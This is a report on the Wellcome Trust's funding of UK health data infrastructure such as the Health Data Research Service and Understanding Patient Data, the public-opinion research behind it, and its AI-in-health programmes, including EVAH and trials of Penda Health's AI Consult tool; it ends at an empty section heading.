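# The Wellcome Trust's work on health data, AI and biosecurity policy

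## What is the Wellcome Trust, and what has it paid for in health data?

The Wellcome Trust, or Wellcome, is a charitable foundation in London that funds health research around the world. It was established in 1936 under the will of Sir Henry Wellcome, a drug manufacturer. Dividends from his company funded it at first. Since the company was sold, its money has come from investments, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Wellcome Trust*. Most of Wellcome's spending goes to researchers, but it also pays for the systems that research depends on and tries to influence the rules around them. That work covers patient data (information from health and care records), artificial intelligence, and biological research that someone could use to cause harm.

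Wellcome held investments worth £39.9 billion on 30 September 2025, according to its *Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its charitable spending in the year to that date was £1.9 billion, up from £1.6 billion the year before. It plans to spend £16 billion over the ten years to 2032, compared with roughly £10 billion in the previous ten. It spent £5.2 billion in the first three years and will comfortably exceed the target if it continues at its present rate. In *Science works for health. Now let's make it work for everyone*, its chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, now gives the figure as "more than" £16 billion.

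Røttingen, who began his career as a physician scientist, took over in January 2024. Under the current strategy, much of the money supports discovery research, which is driven by scientists' curiosity rather than a set application. The rest goes mainly to work on infectious disease, mental health and the health effects of climate change. Wellcome also wants at least a quarter of its active research investments to be in Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia by 2030.

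Wellcome's only source of funds is its investment portfolio, so it doesn't have to win over donors each year or rely on a ministry to set its budget. Its permanent endowment lets it support projects that are slow to show results. A shared database or computer system makes no discovery by itself and may take a decade to prove useful, so it is hard to fund through an ordinary three-year research grant. In a witness statement to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, Røttingen (2025) listed influencing policy and practice alongside funding research as ways in which Wellcome pursues its mission. He argued in Wellcome's 2025 annual report summary that a discovery has not fulfilled its purpose until it reaches the people who would benefit. Wellcome's financial independence also means that it answers to its own Board of Governors and not to voters, which matters more when it pays for part of a public service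 than when it funds a laboratory.

### How NHS records reach researchers

The National Health Service (NHS) has records on almost everyone in the UK, but no single body holds them all. GP practices and hospitals each hold part of a patient's history, and prescriptions and deaths are recorded in separate collections. Each collection has a data controller, the organisation legally responsible for deciding who may use it and why. A researcher who needs several collections therefore has to get approval from several controllers.

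Wellcome's *National data service will simplify access to health data for research* describes what slows researchers down. They may have to apply separately for each dataset and for each region they want to compare. Data holders often collect, sort and store data differently, so someone has to reconcile the datasets before analysis can start. Some records are not available to researchers at national or regional level.

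A secure data environment addresses a different problem, the risk of handing out copies of records. It is a controlled computer system, which some organisations call a trusted research environment. Staff first remove details such as names and addresses. Researchers who pass checks can then log in and analyse the records without taking them away. Only results, such as a table of survival rates, should leave the system, and only after someone has checked that they reveal nothing about an individual. NHS bodies in England already run a network of regional environments. The NHS's *Secure Data Environment survey* lists universities, charities, local councils and drug companies among the users.

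A secure data environment can still be slow to use. A researcher may wait a year for access, or need three environments that do not connect.

### Health Data Research UK

From 2013 to 2018 Wellcome was one of ten funders of the Farr Institute, a UK research partnership that focused at first on linking records. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national institute for health data science with broader aims, followed it in 2018. HDR UK's *£54 million funding to transform health through data science* (2018) lists nine funders: the Medical Research Council, a government research funder that coordinated the investment, the British Heart Foundation, Wellcome and six public bodies. Of the £54 million, £30 million went to six sites made up of 22 universities and research institutes, and the rest was for training and further sites. One of the six sites was in Cambridge and included the Wellcome Sanger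 Institute, a genetics centre whose main funder is Wellcome. HDR UK did not break the money down by funder, and no figure for Wellcome's share has been found.

Wellcome then dropped out of the core group. When the institute won a second five years of funding, HDR UK's *£70 million award to transform potential of UK health data* (2023) again listed nine funders, with Cancer Research UK now included and Wellcome absent. Wellcome is also missing from the current list in HDR UK's *Our Funders*. Neither side appears to have given a public reason. Some ties remained. HDR UK's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2023* (2024) gives Wellcome's London headquarters as the institute's registered office, and a doctoral programme bearing Wellcome's name has trained five small cohorts of students in health data science and AI.

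The institute has mostly built links between organisations that hold data and researchers who want to use it. It set up an alliance of data-holding organisations, which had 118 members by 2025, according to HDR UK's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2026). It also runs an online catalogue, the Gateway, where researchers can see which datasets exist. A centre it runs with the British Heart Foundation has given approved studies access to linked data on more than 60 million people.

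The clearest evidence that this was worth doing came from the pandemic. Researchers analysed the electronic records of all 46 million adults in England to look for blood clots after Covid-19 vaccination, a side effect so rare that a smaller study could have missed it. In Scotland, the EAVE II study used records from 5.4 million people and, according to HDR UK, produced the first real-world evidence that the vaccines were effective.

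Wellcome deserves little of the credit for this, as it was one of nine early partners and most of the institute's money now comes from the government. The Charity Commission's *Health Data Research UK* entry shows that government grants made up £13.3 million of its £14.9 million income in 2024/25. HDR UK also had no power to make data controllers share data, and in 2025 its director, Andrew Morris, still described the system as "slow and fragmented".

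### The Health Data Research Service

In November 2024 Cathie Sudlow, a former chief scientist of HDR UK, published a review of the UK's health data that three senior officials had commissioned. Its central recommendation was a national service for access to the data. On 7 April 2025 the government and Wellcome announced such a service, the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), with up to £600 million in funding. HDRS is a separate organisation from HDR UK.

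The Health Secretary, Wes Streeting (2025), told Parliament that the government would put up to £500 million into the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) and Wellcome would put in £100 million, making Wellcome the "first charitable funder" and leaving room for others. Wellcome's share is a sixth of the maximum total and about a twentieth of what it spends in a year. For at least its first five years, the service will be based at the Wellcome Genome Campus near Cambridge. The Sanger Institute and Genomics England, the government-owned company that runs national genome sequencing projects, are already there. Wellcome is enlarging the campus from 125 acres to 440. It is therefore both funder and host, and a successful HDRS would presumably help draw companies to the site.

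The main promise is a single access point. NHS England's blog post *Health Data Research Service* gives the example of an imaginary researcher who wants to know why some people recover from heart attacks faster than others. She needs hospital records for the attack and its treatment, GP records for the patients' health before and afterwards, and prescriptions to see which drugs they took. Under the old system, she spends months getting approval for the hospital data, then more months trying to link it to the GP and prescription records. If she wants to compare England with Wales, she may have to start again with another set of forms.

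Under the plan, the researcher would make one application, on standard terms, and work in a secure environment where the records are already linked. The officials put the wait at "a matter of weeks", but that was an aim for a service that did not yet exist, and the post includes no timings from real applications. She would still need approval and could not take the records away.

The officials also want HDRS to offer scans, laboratory results and genetic data, help trial organisers, and link health records with information such as environmental data.

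It is less clear how the linking will work. Wellcome has said that records will stay in the existing secure data environments, under their present controllers. On that account, HDRS would be a shared point of access to those environments, with no giant new database. But the heart attack researcher needs each patient's hospital and GP records together. If two environments hold them, either one must send an extract to the other, or the software must run part of the analysis in each and combine the results. Both options are possible, but they require the controllers to agree.

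HDRS is a government company, despite Wellcome's £100 million. The *Health Data Research Service candidate pack* for its first chair describes the health department as the shareholder, with some decisions reserved to it. Ministers announced Baroness Nicola Blackwood's appointment as chair on 25 November 2025, according to Digital Health's *Blackwood appointed as chair of the Health Data Research Service*. She has also chaired Genomics England since 2020. Melanie Ivarsson became chief executive in early 2026. She had led the clinical trials of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, according to Health Business' *New CEO appointed to Health Data Research Service*.

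The government said in its press release, *Prime Minister turbocharges medical research*, that access would improve "from the end of 2026". On 6 December 2026 the service announced £7.2 million for eleven projects, described in HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026). One links 750,000 NHS heart scans to patients' wider records, and another compares children's treatment across fourteen hospitals. A further 43 projects are improving the underlying technology. These are useful trials of the idea, but the original date looks hard to meet with less than a month left, since HDRS still described itself as "being built" and no announcement that the single access point had opened has come to light.

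### Objections to central access

In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential, which campaigns on the confidentiality of medical records, says that research bodies work around patients' choices instead of honouring them, and questions whether institutions keep their word. Patients in England can choose whether the NHS shares data from their health records for research and planning, with some exceptions (NHS, *Choose if data from your health records is shared for research*, 2023). medConfidential does not oppose research on NHS data, but it wants the NHS App to show each patient every project that uses their data.

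The campaigners' main example is an AI model that a team linked to HDR UK trained on patient records inside NHS England's secure data environment. By medConfidential's account, the project was paused for breaking the rules before the team had asked for any results to be checked and released, yet the team had already publicised the model's success. This is one side of a dispute, but the technical problem remains whoever is right. A secure data environment protects patients partly because someone inspects what comes out. A person can read a table of averages and see that it identifies nobody, but can't check a very large AI model that way, and the model may have absorbed pieces of the records it was trained on. The campaigners propose building and testing such models inside the environment and letting out only the medical findings.

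Companies' use of patient records was contentious before HDRS. In 2016 NHS England abandoned care.data, a scheme to pool GP records centrally, after a long dispute over consent and which companies might get the data. HDRS will be open to approved researchers from companies as well as universities, and the drug industry's trade association has asked for "an integral role" in designing it. Some patients object to any company profiting from their records, even if the analysis takes place in a secure room.

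The government and NHS England have offered several safeguards in reply:

- Researchers will see records without direct identifiers, in secure environments, and the data will not leave NHS systems.
- NHS England will allow access only where a direct benefit to NHS patients is likely.
- There will be independent oversight, with regular public reports on who uses the data and what comes of it.

These protect well against files being stolen or carelessly copied, but do less for patients who never wanted to take part. The public reports could help those patients, but a general report is much weaker than the personal record of uses that medConfidential is asking for.

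The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, who advises on the proper use of confidential health information, gave HDRS conditional support. Responding to the government's announcement, she called access to data essential for researchers and said that people are keen to see it used when the right safeguards exist. In her view, keeping their trust depends on security, clear public benefit and "full transparency around data access and use". She spoke of working with others to ensure that HDRS meets these expectations, but did not say that its design already does.

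The campaigners also point out that HDRS has funding for only five years. Wellcome could afford to extend its own contribution, but a future government would have to decide whether to renew the larger public share.

### Our Future Health

Wellcome also funds research programmes that people choose to join, which avoids much of the argument about consent. It is one of five core funders of UK Biobank, a long-running study whose participants agreed to let researchers use their health data. On 17 September 2025 it became a funding partner of Our Future Health, the UK's largest health research programme, which recruits adult volunteers.

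The announcement by Our Future Health (2025) does not state how much Wellcome contributed, and no figure was found elsewhere. Wellcome gets a seat on the Founders Board, through which the charities and companies that jointly fund the programme help govern it. Michael Dunn, Wellcome's director of discovery research, said that Wellcome wanted to help more researchers use the resource and to make sure that it was trustworthy. He also stressed that the volunteers should reflect the UK population, including communities that earlier studies had under-represented. Volunteer studies have their participants' consent, but they usually have to work to recruit beyond the people who are easiest to reach. Records from the whole NHS include nearly everyone, whether or not they are willing.

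## How has Wellcome tried to earn public trust and shape the rules for data and AI?

Wellcome was studying what people think about companies using their health records long before it agreed to fund the Health Data Research Service (HDRS). Earlier research for the Royal Statistical Society had suggested that most people opposed sharing health records with private companies. In June 2015, while the care.data dispute was still running, Wellcome commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out whether people felt the same about every kind of company and use.

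### The One-Way Mirror

Ipsos MORI ran workshops and then a survey for *The One-Way Mirror* (2016). In September and October 2015, 246 people took part in sixteen workshops around Great Britain. Eight of the workshops were full-day sessions with the general public. The rest were for doctors, people with long-term conditions, and participants in a long-running research study.

Each group discussed four or six examples of data use. In one, an NHS trust hired a company to analyse what happened to its patients. In another, insurers used hospital data to calculate premiums. In a third example, the researchers first described a public regulator checking a blood pressure drug for side effects, then replaced the regulator with a drug company to see what difference that made.

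Most of the public knew little about how the NHS uses data, and some were shocked that private companies had any part in healthcare. People were used to shops and apps profiting from their data, and to giving a doctor information for their own care. A company using NHS records fitted neither pattern, and many people judged it by their general distrust of business. The title comes from a patient's image of a one-way mirror, through which companies can watch people who can't see them.

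According to the researchers, people judged the examples by asking four questions, always in the same order:

1. Why does the organisation want the data, and will the public clearly benefit?
2. Who will use it, and can people trust them to act in the public interest?
3. What does it contain, and could it identify anyone?
4. How will the organisation store and protect it?

Participants rejected any proposal that failed on the first question, however well it did on the others. They saw no public benefit in insurers using hospital data, so better security would not have changed their minds. They also ruled out use by marketing companies and any resale of the data. They were more tolerant of drug companies. Most disliked the profit motive but accepted that the companies needed data to develop medicines, as long as someone regulated them. A secure data environment mainly deals with the last two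 questions, so on this evidence it can't make an unpopular use acceptable.

The survey followed in November and December 2015, with 2,017 adults interviewed at home. Of these, 54% supported companies using health data for research and 26% opposed it. When told that the research would not otherwise happen, 61% preferred to let companies have the data and 25% to lose the research. Support was much lower for using anonymised records to market health products (37%) or set insurance prices (26%), and 17% did not want companies to have health data for research under any circumstances.

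The answers on consent are hard to reconcile with the rest. More than half of respondents wanted the NHS to ask their permission before sharing data with companies, even if some research could not go ahead as a result. Yet 61% had said they would rather companies had access than lose the research. People in the workshops also tended to start the day wanting consent for everything, but they changed their minds when they came across projects they liked where asking everyone would be impractical. The survey respondents had no such discussion, so their answers may depend heavily on which loss the question mentioned.

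The survey also included an experiment in which researchers described a different safeguard, or none, to each group of respondents. Among those who heard of no safeguard, 49% agreed with data sharing, compared with 56% to 64% in the other groups. No single safeguard did much better than the rest. This is encouraging for anyone designing a data service, but it suggests that people were responding to the mention of a safeguard and had little basis for judging whether it would work.

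### What has changed since 2016?

Wellcome helped to start the project Understanding Patient Data (UPD) and still helps to fund it. UPD's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a more recent survey of 1,279 UK adults, from May 2026. Only 42% supported the NHS working with drug companies on patient data, and 35% supported it working with technology companies.

The 42% support for NHS partnerships with drug companies isn't directly comparable with the 54% of 2015, because the older survey asked face to face about research by companies in general. Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026) reports only 46% support for partnerships with universities, and few people would conclude from this that the public has turned against universities. Support for work with drug companies was 48% in the same survey a few months earlier, which is a better sign of change. Confidence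 that the NHS has strong protections for health data also fell, from 58% in July 2025 to 52%.

Understanding Patient Data gives more prominence to another figure, that 89% of people are comfortable with the use of their own health data. This includes the 49% who said it depends on the situation. Only 40% said they were comfortable without adding a condition, which is a much weaker mandate. The four questions from 2016 are a reasonable guide to what the other 49% might want to know.

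### Understanding Patient Data

Understanding Patient Data (UPD) began in 2016 as a two-year project to help patients, the public and health workers talk about how the NHS uses data. Wellcome supported it alongside the Medical Research Council, the Economic and Social Research Council, the health department and Public Health England. Wellcome also hosted the project and extended it beyond the first two years. UPD doesn't hold patient data or decide who may use that data.

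Much of Understanding Patient Data's work is explanation. It has produced animations, a glossary, easy-read guides and answers to common questions, all free for other organisations to reuse. For one project, it ran workshops across the UK on how to describe secure data environments. Its *Annual Report 2023-24* notes that participants did not want to learn how these differ from trusted research environments.

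UPD also commissions research. In a 2025 survey of 1,004 people in England, 61% wrongly believed the NHS already had a single record for each patient. Another project looked at how health services record the ethnicity of Gypsy, Roma and Traveller people. Most participants said nobody had ever asked them their ethnicity, and when someone did, the form often had no category for them. Many took this to mean they did not belong there, according to UPD's *Annual Report 2024-25*. This work is useful because people missing from the records are also missing from any research that uses them, and a data service might not do it for itself.

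Some of UPD's recent conclusions are less secure. In the May 2026 survey, 27% of respondents thought they had opted out of sharing their health data, while the official opt-out rate in England was about 5.6%. The survey covered the whole UK and there are other ways to opt out, but confusion probably explains much of the gap. UPD uses the self-reported group to describe people who opt out. It finds them better informed than average and more confident in NHS security, and concludes that opting out reflects caution and a wish for control more than opposition. If most of this group have not actually opted out, their answers are poor evidence about people who have.

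UPD's claim that stories about risk reach audiences 110 times larger than stories about benefits has a similar weakness. The calculation compares the outlets' total monthly audiences, which were more than 470 million visitors for the risk stories and about 4.3 million for the benefit stories. It doesn't count how many people read the stories, so the larger figure would include someone who visited the Daily Mail's website only for the football.

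### Wellcome leaves, then comes back

In 2021 an NHS plan to collect GP records from across England for research and planning set off another dispute, and more than 1.3 million people opted out in a single month. Wellcome had been funding UPD to explain such schemes to the public, and to explain public concerns to the officials behind them. UPD had published its view of the scheme in May and a list of what needed to happen next in June.

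Wellcome chose that summer to end its support. Health policy experts criticised the decision, and Research Professional News quoted a description of it as the "wrong thing at the wrong time". The decision also seems to have come early, since Understanding Patient Data's *Annual Report 2019-20* (2021) had mentioned a renewed five-year funding term. Understanding Patient Data published a blog post about the changes to its funding, according to its *Annual Report 2020-21* (2022). No explanation from Wellcome itself has been found, and without one the criticism of the timing looks fair.

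UPD left Wellcome at the end of September 2021. For the next year and a half it used leftover money to finish its projects while those involved discussed whether to close it. In December 2022 it announced that it would move to the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, welcomed the end of "a period of uncertainty" and called UPD a bridge between the public and the users of health data. The move took effect in April 2023.

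Wellcome helped fund the new arrangement, contributing £299,816 for the two years to April 2025, just under a third of the £950,232 income of Understanding Patient Data (UPD). NHS England contributed £300,000, and the Medical Research Council and the government-funded National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) together gave the same amount as Wellcome. In April 2025 UPD announced another five years of funding from Wellcome, those three bodies, the health department and the government's Office for Life Sciences. The announcement does not include the total or Wellcome's share.

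Wellcome still funds the project but no longer runs it. Its contribution over those two years was small by its standards, at about 0.3% of the £100 million it has promised to HDRS.

An evaluation by the consultancy Apteligen helped UPD win the new money. Apteligen interviewed 17 people from outside organisations, surveyed 40 more, and looked at media feedback, web traffic and citations. Understanding Patient Data (2024) reports "strong evidence" that people in the field see UPD as independent and neutral about the use of patient data. According to the evaluation, UPD also made patients, health workers and policy staff better informed, and saved money elsewhere in the system.

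The finding on reputation is believable because the interviewees were the right people to ask. The claim about patients is weaker, because UPD commissioned the evaluation while looking for funds and most of the evidence came from organisations that already knew its work. In a 2023 Health Foundation survey, which UPD cites, 61% of the UK public knew very little or nothing about what the NHS does with data. Such a small team could hardly have changed that alone, but the survey result is a reason to think of UPD mainly as an adviser to professionals.

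The independence of Understanding Patient Data (UPD) matters more now that its funders are building HDRS. On 7 April 2025, UPD welcomed the service as "a valuable step". Eight days later it announced new funding from a group that included Wellcome and the health department. According to UPD's staff and governance page, two Wellcome employees who used to work for UPD share a seat on its steering group. On the same page, UPD promises to comment in its own voice and make its own daily decisions.

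There is no sign that the funders have softened UPD's views. UPD welcomed HDRS, but it had already supported better access to data for years. In its 2026 report, it was also fairly blunt with the government, warning that better communications "cannot make an incoherent system trustworthy". Its independence would face a harder test if it concluded that HDRS itself had broken a promise to patients.

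### The Ada Lovelace Institute

Wellcome had a smaller part in the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, established it in 2018 and committed £5 million over five years. Before the launch, the foundation spent six months bringing together organisations that wanted clearer ethical rules for new technology. Nuffield named Wellcome one of eight "contributing partners", along with the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the industry body techUK.

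The announcement does not mention any money from Wellcome. Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* again describes the £5 million as Nuffield's and Wellcome as a partner. On its funders page, the institute thanks the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, for additional funding. The page lists Wellcome only among the organisations that collaborated to set the institute up. No direct grant from Wellcome to the institute has been found, either at its founding or since, so it would be wrong to call Wellcome a financial co-founder.

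In 2020, while UPD was still at Wellcome, it worked with the institute on *Foundations of Fairness*, a study of how people feel about outside organisations using NHS data. Some of Wellcome's money probably reached the project through UPD. Participants cared less about who had the data than about whether the arrangement was fair. They worried that companies would take too much of the value, or that the benefits would go to a few regions. In the accompanying survey of more than 2,000 people, 74% said the public should be involved in decisions about NHS data. The main demand in the 2016 study had been for a public benefit, and people now also wanted a say in what counts as one.

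### Influence on the law

The 2016 study was partly an attempt to influence the government. Hawkes (2016), in *Public supports commercial access to patient records when public benefit is clear*, reported that it was meant to inform a review that Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, was carrying out for the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt. Ipsos MORI had recommended offering opt-outs wherever possible, and England later introduced the national data opt-out, in line with that recommendation. But care.data had already made opt-outs a political issue, so Wellcome's contribution is hard to separate from other influences.

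The study's recommendation that neither the insurance nor the marketing industry should be able to use health data has made slower progress. In July 2026, ten years after the study and with a new Health Bill before Parliament, UPD was still asking for the law to forbid the use of health data for insurance or marketing without consent. It also wanted the law to state who is accountable for decisions and how people's opt-outs will apply across data programmes, including HDRS.

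Wellcome has also lobbied Parliament directly on data law. Natalie Banner managed its parliamentary advocacy on data protection and GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, before leading UPD while it was at Wellcome, according to Precision Medicine Forum's *Dr Natalie Banner*.

UPD continued to brief Parliament after it left Wellcome. When the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill reached the House of Lords, UPD sent about 30 members a briefing on what the bill would mean for health data, and Baroness Bennett praised it in the chamber. The briefing was UPD's work, not a Wellcome submission, though Wellcome was partly funding UPD. Her praise is evidence that peers read the briefing, but not that it changed the law. The bill fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 election. A successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025.

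The House of Lords inquiry of 2017 was an early opportunity to shape the rules for AI. Raza (2018) notes in *AI in healthcare* that the committee drew on more than 223 pieces of written evidence and made 74 recommendations. It is unclear whether Wellcome submitted evidence, as no submission from it has been found.

UPD has taken up AI more recently. It signed an open letter asking the government to make every department follow a common standard for disclosing its use of algorithms. In October 2026 it published an article, listed in Understanding Patient Data's *News*, on whether England could avoid a "Wild West" of AI-supported clinical tools.

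Public opinion on AI in health care is at least as sensitive to wording as opinion on company access. In a May 2026 survey by Understanding Patient Data (UPD), only 35% supported using AI tools to free up time for doctors and nurses. A 2025 Health Foundation survey, summarised by UPD, found 54% in favour of AI in NHS patient care, and much higher support when a health professional would check the AI's decisions.

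## What work on AI has Wellcome funded?

Wellcome's early work on AI in health was mostly about ethics. Besides playing a small part in setting up the Ada Lovelace Institute, it commissioned a 2018 report from the think tank Future Advocacy on the ethical, social and political problems AI could cause in health care. The report covered uses from drug research to apps for patients. It also covered whether AI would narrow or widen health inequalities, how governments should regulate it, and what would make an algorithm and its makers trustworthy.

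Wellcome also faced these questions when it built its own software. Its in-house team, Wellcome Data Labs, made Reach, a tool that searched policy documents for references to scientific research. Social scientists worked with the developers to look for possible harms while the team could still change the design. A tool like Reach could, for example, undervalue research that matters mainly in countries whose governments publish little online. Later, the Mental Health Data Prize paid teams in stages to use existing data to study what helps young people with anxiety and depression.

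Wellcome's newest AI programme returns to the question about inequality, and tries to answer it by testing tools in clinics.

### Evidence for AI in Health

On 20 February 2026, Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation announced US$60 million for tests of AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. The three-year programme is called Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH). It is the second investment from a US$300 million partnership that the three foundations launched in 2024, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). The announcement gives only the joint total, so Wellcome's share is unclear.

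The case for the programme is strong. A *Lancet* study cited in the announcement found 86 randomised trials of AI health tools between 2018 and 2023, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries. A tool that works in a Boston hospital may do badly in a rural clinic where patients have different diseases, staff speak another language and there is no laboratory. Developers in poorer countries also often lack the money to test their own tools, as described in Wellcome's *EVAH*.

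Two research organisations run the programme: the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), best known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, and the African Population and Health Research Center. They handle applications and advise on study design, but the three foundations decide who gets the money. Each successful project will have one of the foundations as its lead funder, so an EVAH project isn't necessarily a Wellcome grant.

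EVAH may eventually cover many kinds of AI, including software that reads X-rays or predicts who will fall ill. The first call was only for clinical decision support tools, which help a health worker with a task such as triage, diagnosis or referral. J-PAL's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered two funding routes, depending on how far along a tool was.

| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
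| Largest grant | US$1 million | US$3 million |
| Length | 3 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |
| State of the tool | Ready for use, but with doubts about how it fits into clinics | Stable enough for a large study of its effects |
| Main question | Do health workers use it, and does it work safely in their routine? | Does it improve clinical decisions, patients' health or the running of the health system? |
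| Intended use of the results | Preparing for a later, larger study | Helping governments decide whether to adopt it |

Both pathways allow several kinds of study, but J-PAL gives priority to those that look at more than whether a tool fits into the working day. These studies might also measure costs, referrals, staff workload, trust, patients' health, and differences between groups such as men and women. Pathway B places more weight on health and costs, but even there J-PAL asks for health outcomes only "where possible".

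The rules on method are stricter. J-PAL's *EVAH Request for Proposals (RFP)* (2026), a set of answers to applicants' questions, explains that a study needs to estimate what would have happened without the tool. Comparing a clinic before and after it adopts the tool is generally not enough, because the clinic might have improved anyway. Pathway B applicants must also calculate how many patients they need to detect an effect of a given size.

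### Who could apply, and with what?

The lead organisation had to be registered and working in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, and the project leader had to be based there too. At least 80% of the money had to go to organisations in those regions. Universities, charities, governments and companies could lead a bid, but they needed a partner that treats patients and someone qualified to run the evaluation.

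The tool could come from anywhere. A team in Kenya could test a program built on an American company's language model, and the grant could cover the licence and computing fees for the study. The developer did not have to publish its code or give up its intellectual property, but the results had to be open. This is a sensible compromise, because many health workers will probably use commercial models, and excluding them would leave much of what is in use untested.

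J-PAL also let developers join the evaluation team, and an organisation could both run and evaluate a tool if it managed the conflict of interest. This carries more risk, because a company selling a product has a financial interest in the result and not every study needs an independent oversight committee.

The call excluded:

- apps that patients use without a health worker
- chatbots with no connection to health workers' routines
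- dashboards for managers and policymakers
- tools for managing supplies of medicine
- the training of new AI models, and most other software development.

The first exclusion leaves a large gap, since people can ask a general-purpose chatbot about their symptoms without visiting a clinic. EVAH's first round will not show whether doing so helps or harms them.

To get funding, applicants also had to show that their tool was accurate. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health Initiative Application Guidelines* suggest measures such as sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the tool correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the tool correctly rules out). They also ask about known ways the tool fails. Applicants with little formal evidence could explain why and describe how they would monitor safety during the study.

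Proposals were due on 1 April 2026, and J-PAL expected to tell applicants in June whether a funder wanted to take their project further. In a later notice, reproduced by the grants listing site Granted AI, J-PAL apologised for a delay and promised decisions by mid-July. Projects that a funder wanted to pursue still faced more checks by that funder. No list of winning projects has been found. The US$60 million would fund twenty projects at the Pathway B maximum, but it also has to cover any later calls.

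### AI Consult: good advice, uncertain benefit

A tool called AI Consult shows why EVAH asks for more than accuracy. Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it to check the work of clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool sends what the officer has typed, without the patient's name, to a large language model. If the model finds nothing wrong, a green tick appears. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer can ignore, but the officer must read a red alert before continuing. In one case, a red alert led an officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription.

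An earlier version gave advice only when the officer pressed a button. Staff used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Penda then redesigned it to run in the background during every visit.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of the new version, and its results looked promising. It compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Every clinician who had the tool and answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave.

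One reason for caution is that several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which supplied the model, and others at Penda. Another is that the doctors were judging written records, so some of the improvement may have been in what the officers wrote down rather than in what they did. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

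*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial that followed. The researchers gave 52 clinical officers access to the tool, left 51 without it, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

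Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. These raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a reduction of about a quarter. That would be well worth having from a tool whose language model costs four US cents per patient, but the trial was too small to show whether the effect was real.

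Expert reviewers of 2,000 consultations more often judged the officer's diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. But AI made no clear difference to whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, or to how they managed high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

The trial also showed that officers often did not fully follow good advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, and judged its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in 284 cases. The trial used GPT-4o, now an old model, and the researchers expect newer models to do better. But more than nine in ten of these warnings were already sound, so a more accurate model would not solve the main problem.

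Even advice that an officer follows may make no visible difference, because many people who visit a primary care clinic have something that will clear up by itself. Only about one in fifty patients in this trial had a treatment failure. Improvement was also hard to show at Penda because earlier automated reminders and other efforts had already raised its compliance with guidelines from 40%, the national baseline, to more than 90%. The tool might help more in a rural public clinic, or it might fail there because nobody has time to read the alerts.

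Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial linked no serious harm to the tool but could not rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions might require more than 100,000 patients.

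The trial was not part of EVAH. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and researchers from Wellcome's long-running partnership with the Kenya Medical Research Institute took part. But its results point to a problem for EVAH, which lets researchers measure diagnostic accuracy or compliance with guidelines when health outcomes are too rare to study. AI Consult did well on measures of this kind, but it is still unclear whether its patients were better off. Twenty EVAH studies could each report similar success without showing governments whether the tools improve patients' health.

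The best remedy is probably to combine results. Every EVAH team must let others analyse its findings together with those of the other projects. If the funders also persuade teams to record the same few health outcomes in the same way, studies that are too small on their own could give a useful answer together.

### AI for reviewing research

Wellcome is also funding AI that helps people use existing research. An evidence synthesis gathers the studies on a question, judges their quality and works out what they show as a whole. Producing one can take a team many months, and new studies may soon make it out of date. AI can speed up the searching and sorting, which makes it more practical to maintain a "living" synthesis that is updated as new studies appear.

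Wellcome's *Establishing infrastructure hubs to power evidence synthesis in low- and middle-income countries* offers £1.5 million to £1.9 million for each of five hubs, or £7.5 million to £9.5 million in all. The hubs will last three to five years, and each will specialise in one area outside medicine that affects health: food systems, humanitarian aid, economic growth, social protection, or peace and effective institutions. A food hub might track research on whether greener farming also improves people's diets.

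As with EVAH, the leaders must be based in low- and middle-income countries, but here a company can only be a partner. Wellcome gives a quarter of an application's marks for commitment to equity, the same as for the research plan. Applicants must also follow published guidance on responsible AI in evidence synthesis and explain how they will reduce the risks. An AI system that overlooks important studies could mislead every government that relies on the hub, and the mistake would be hard to spot in a confident, well-written summary.

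### Generative AI in grant applications

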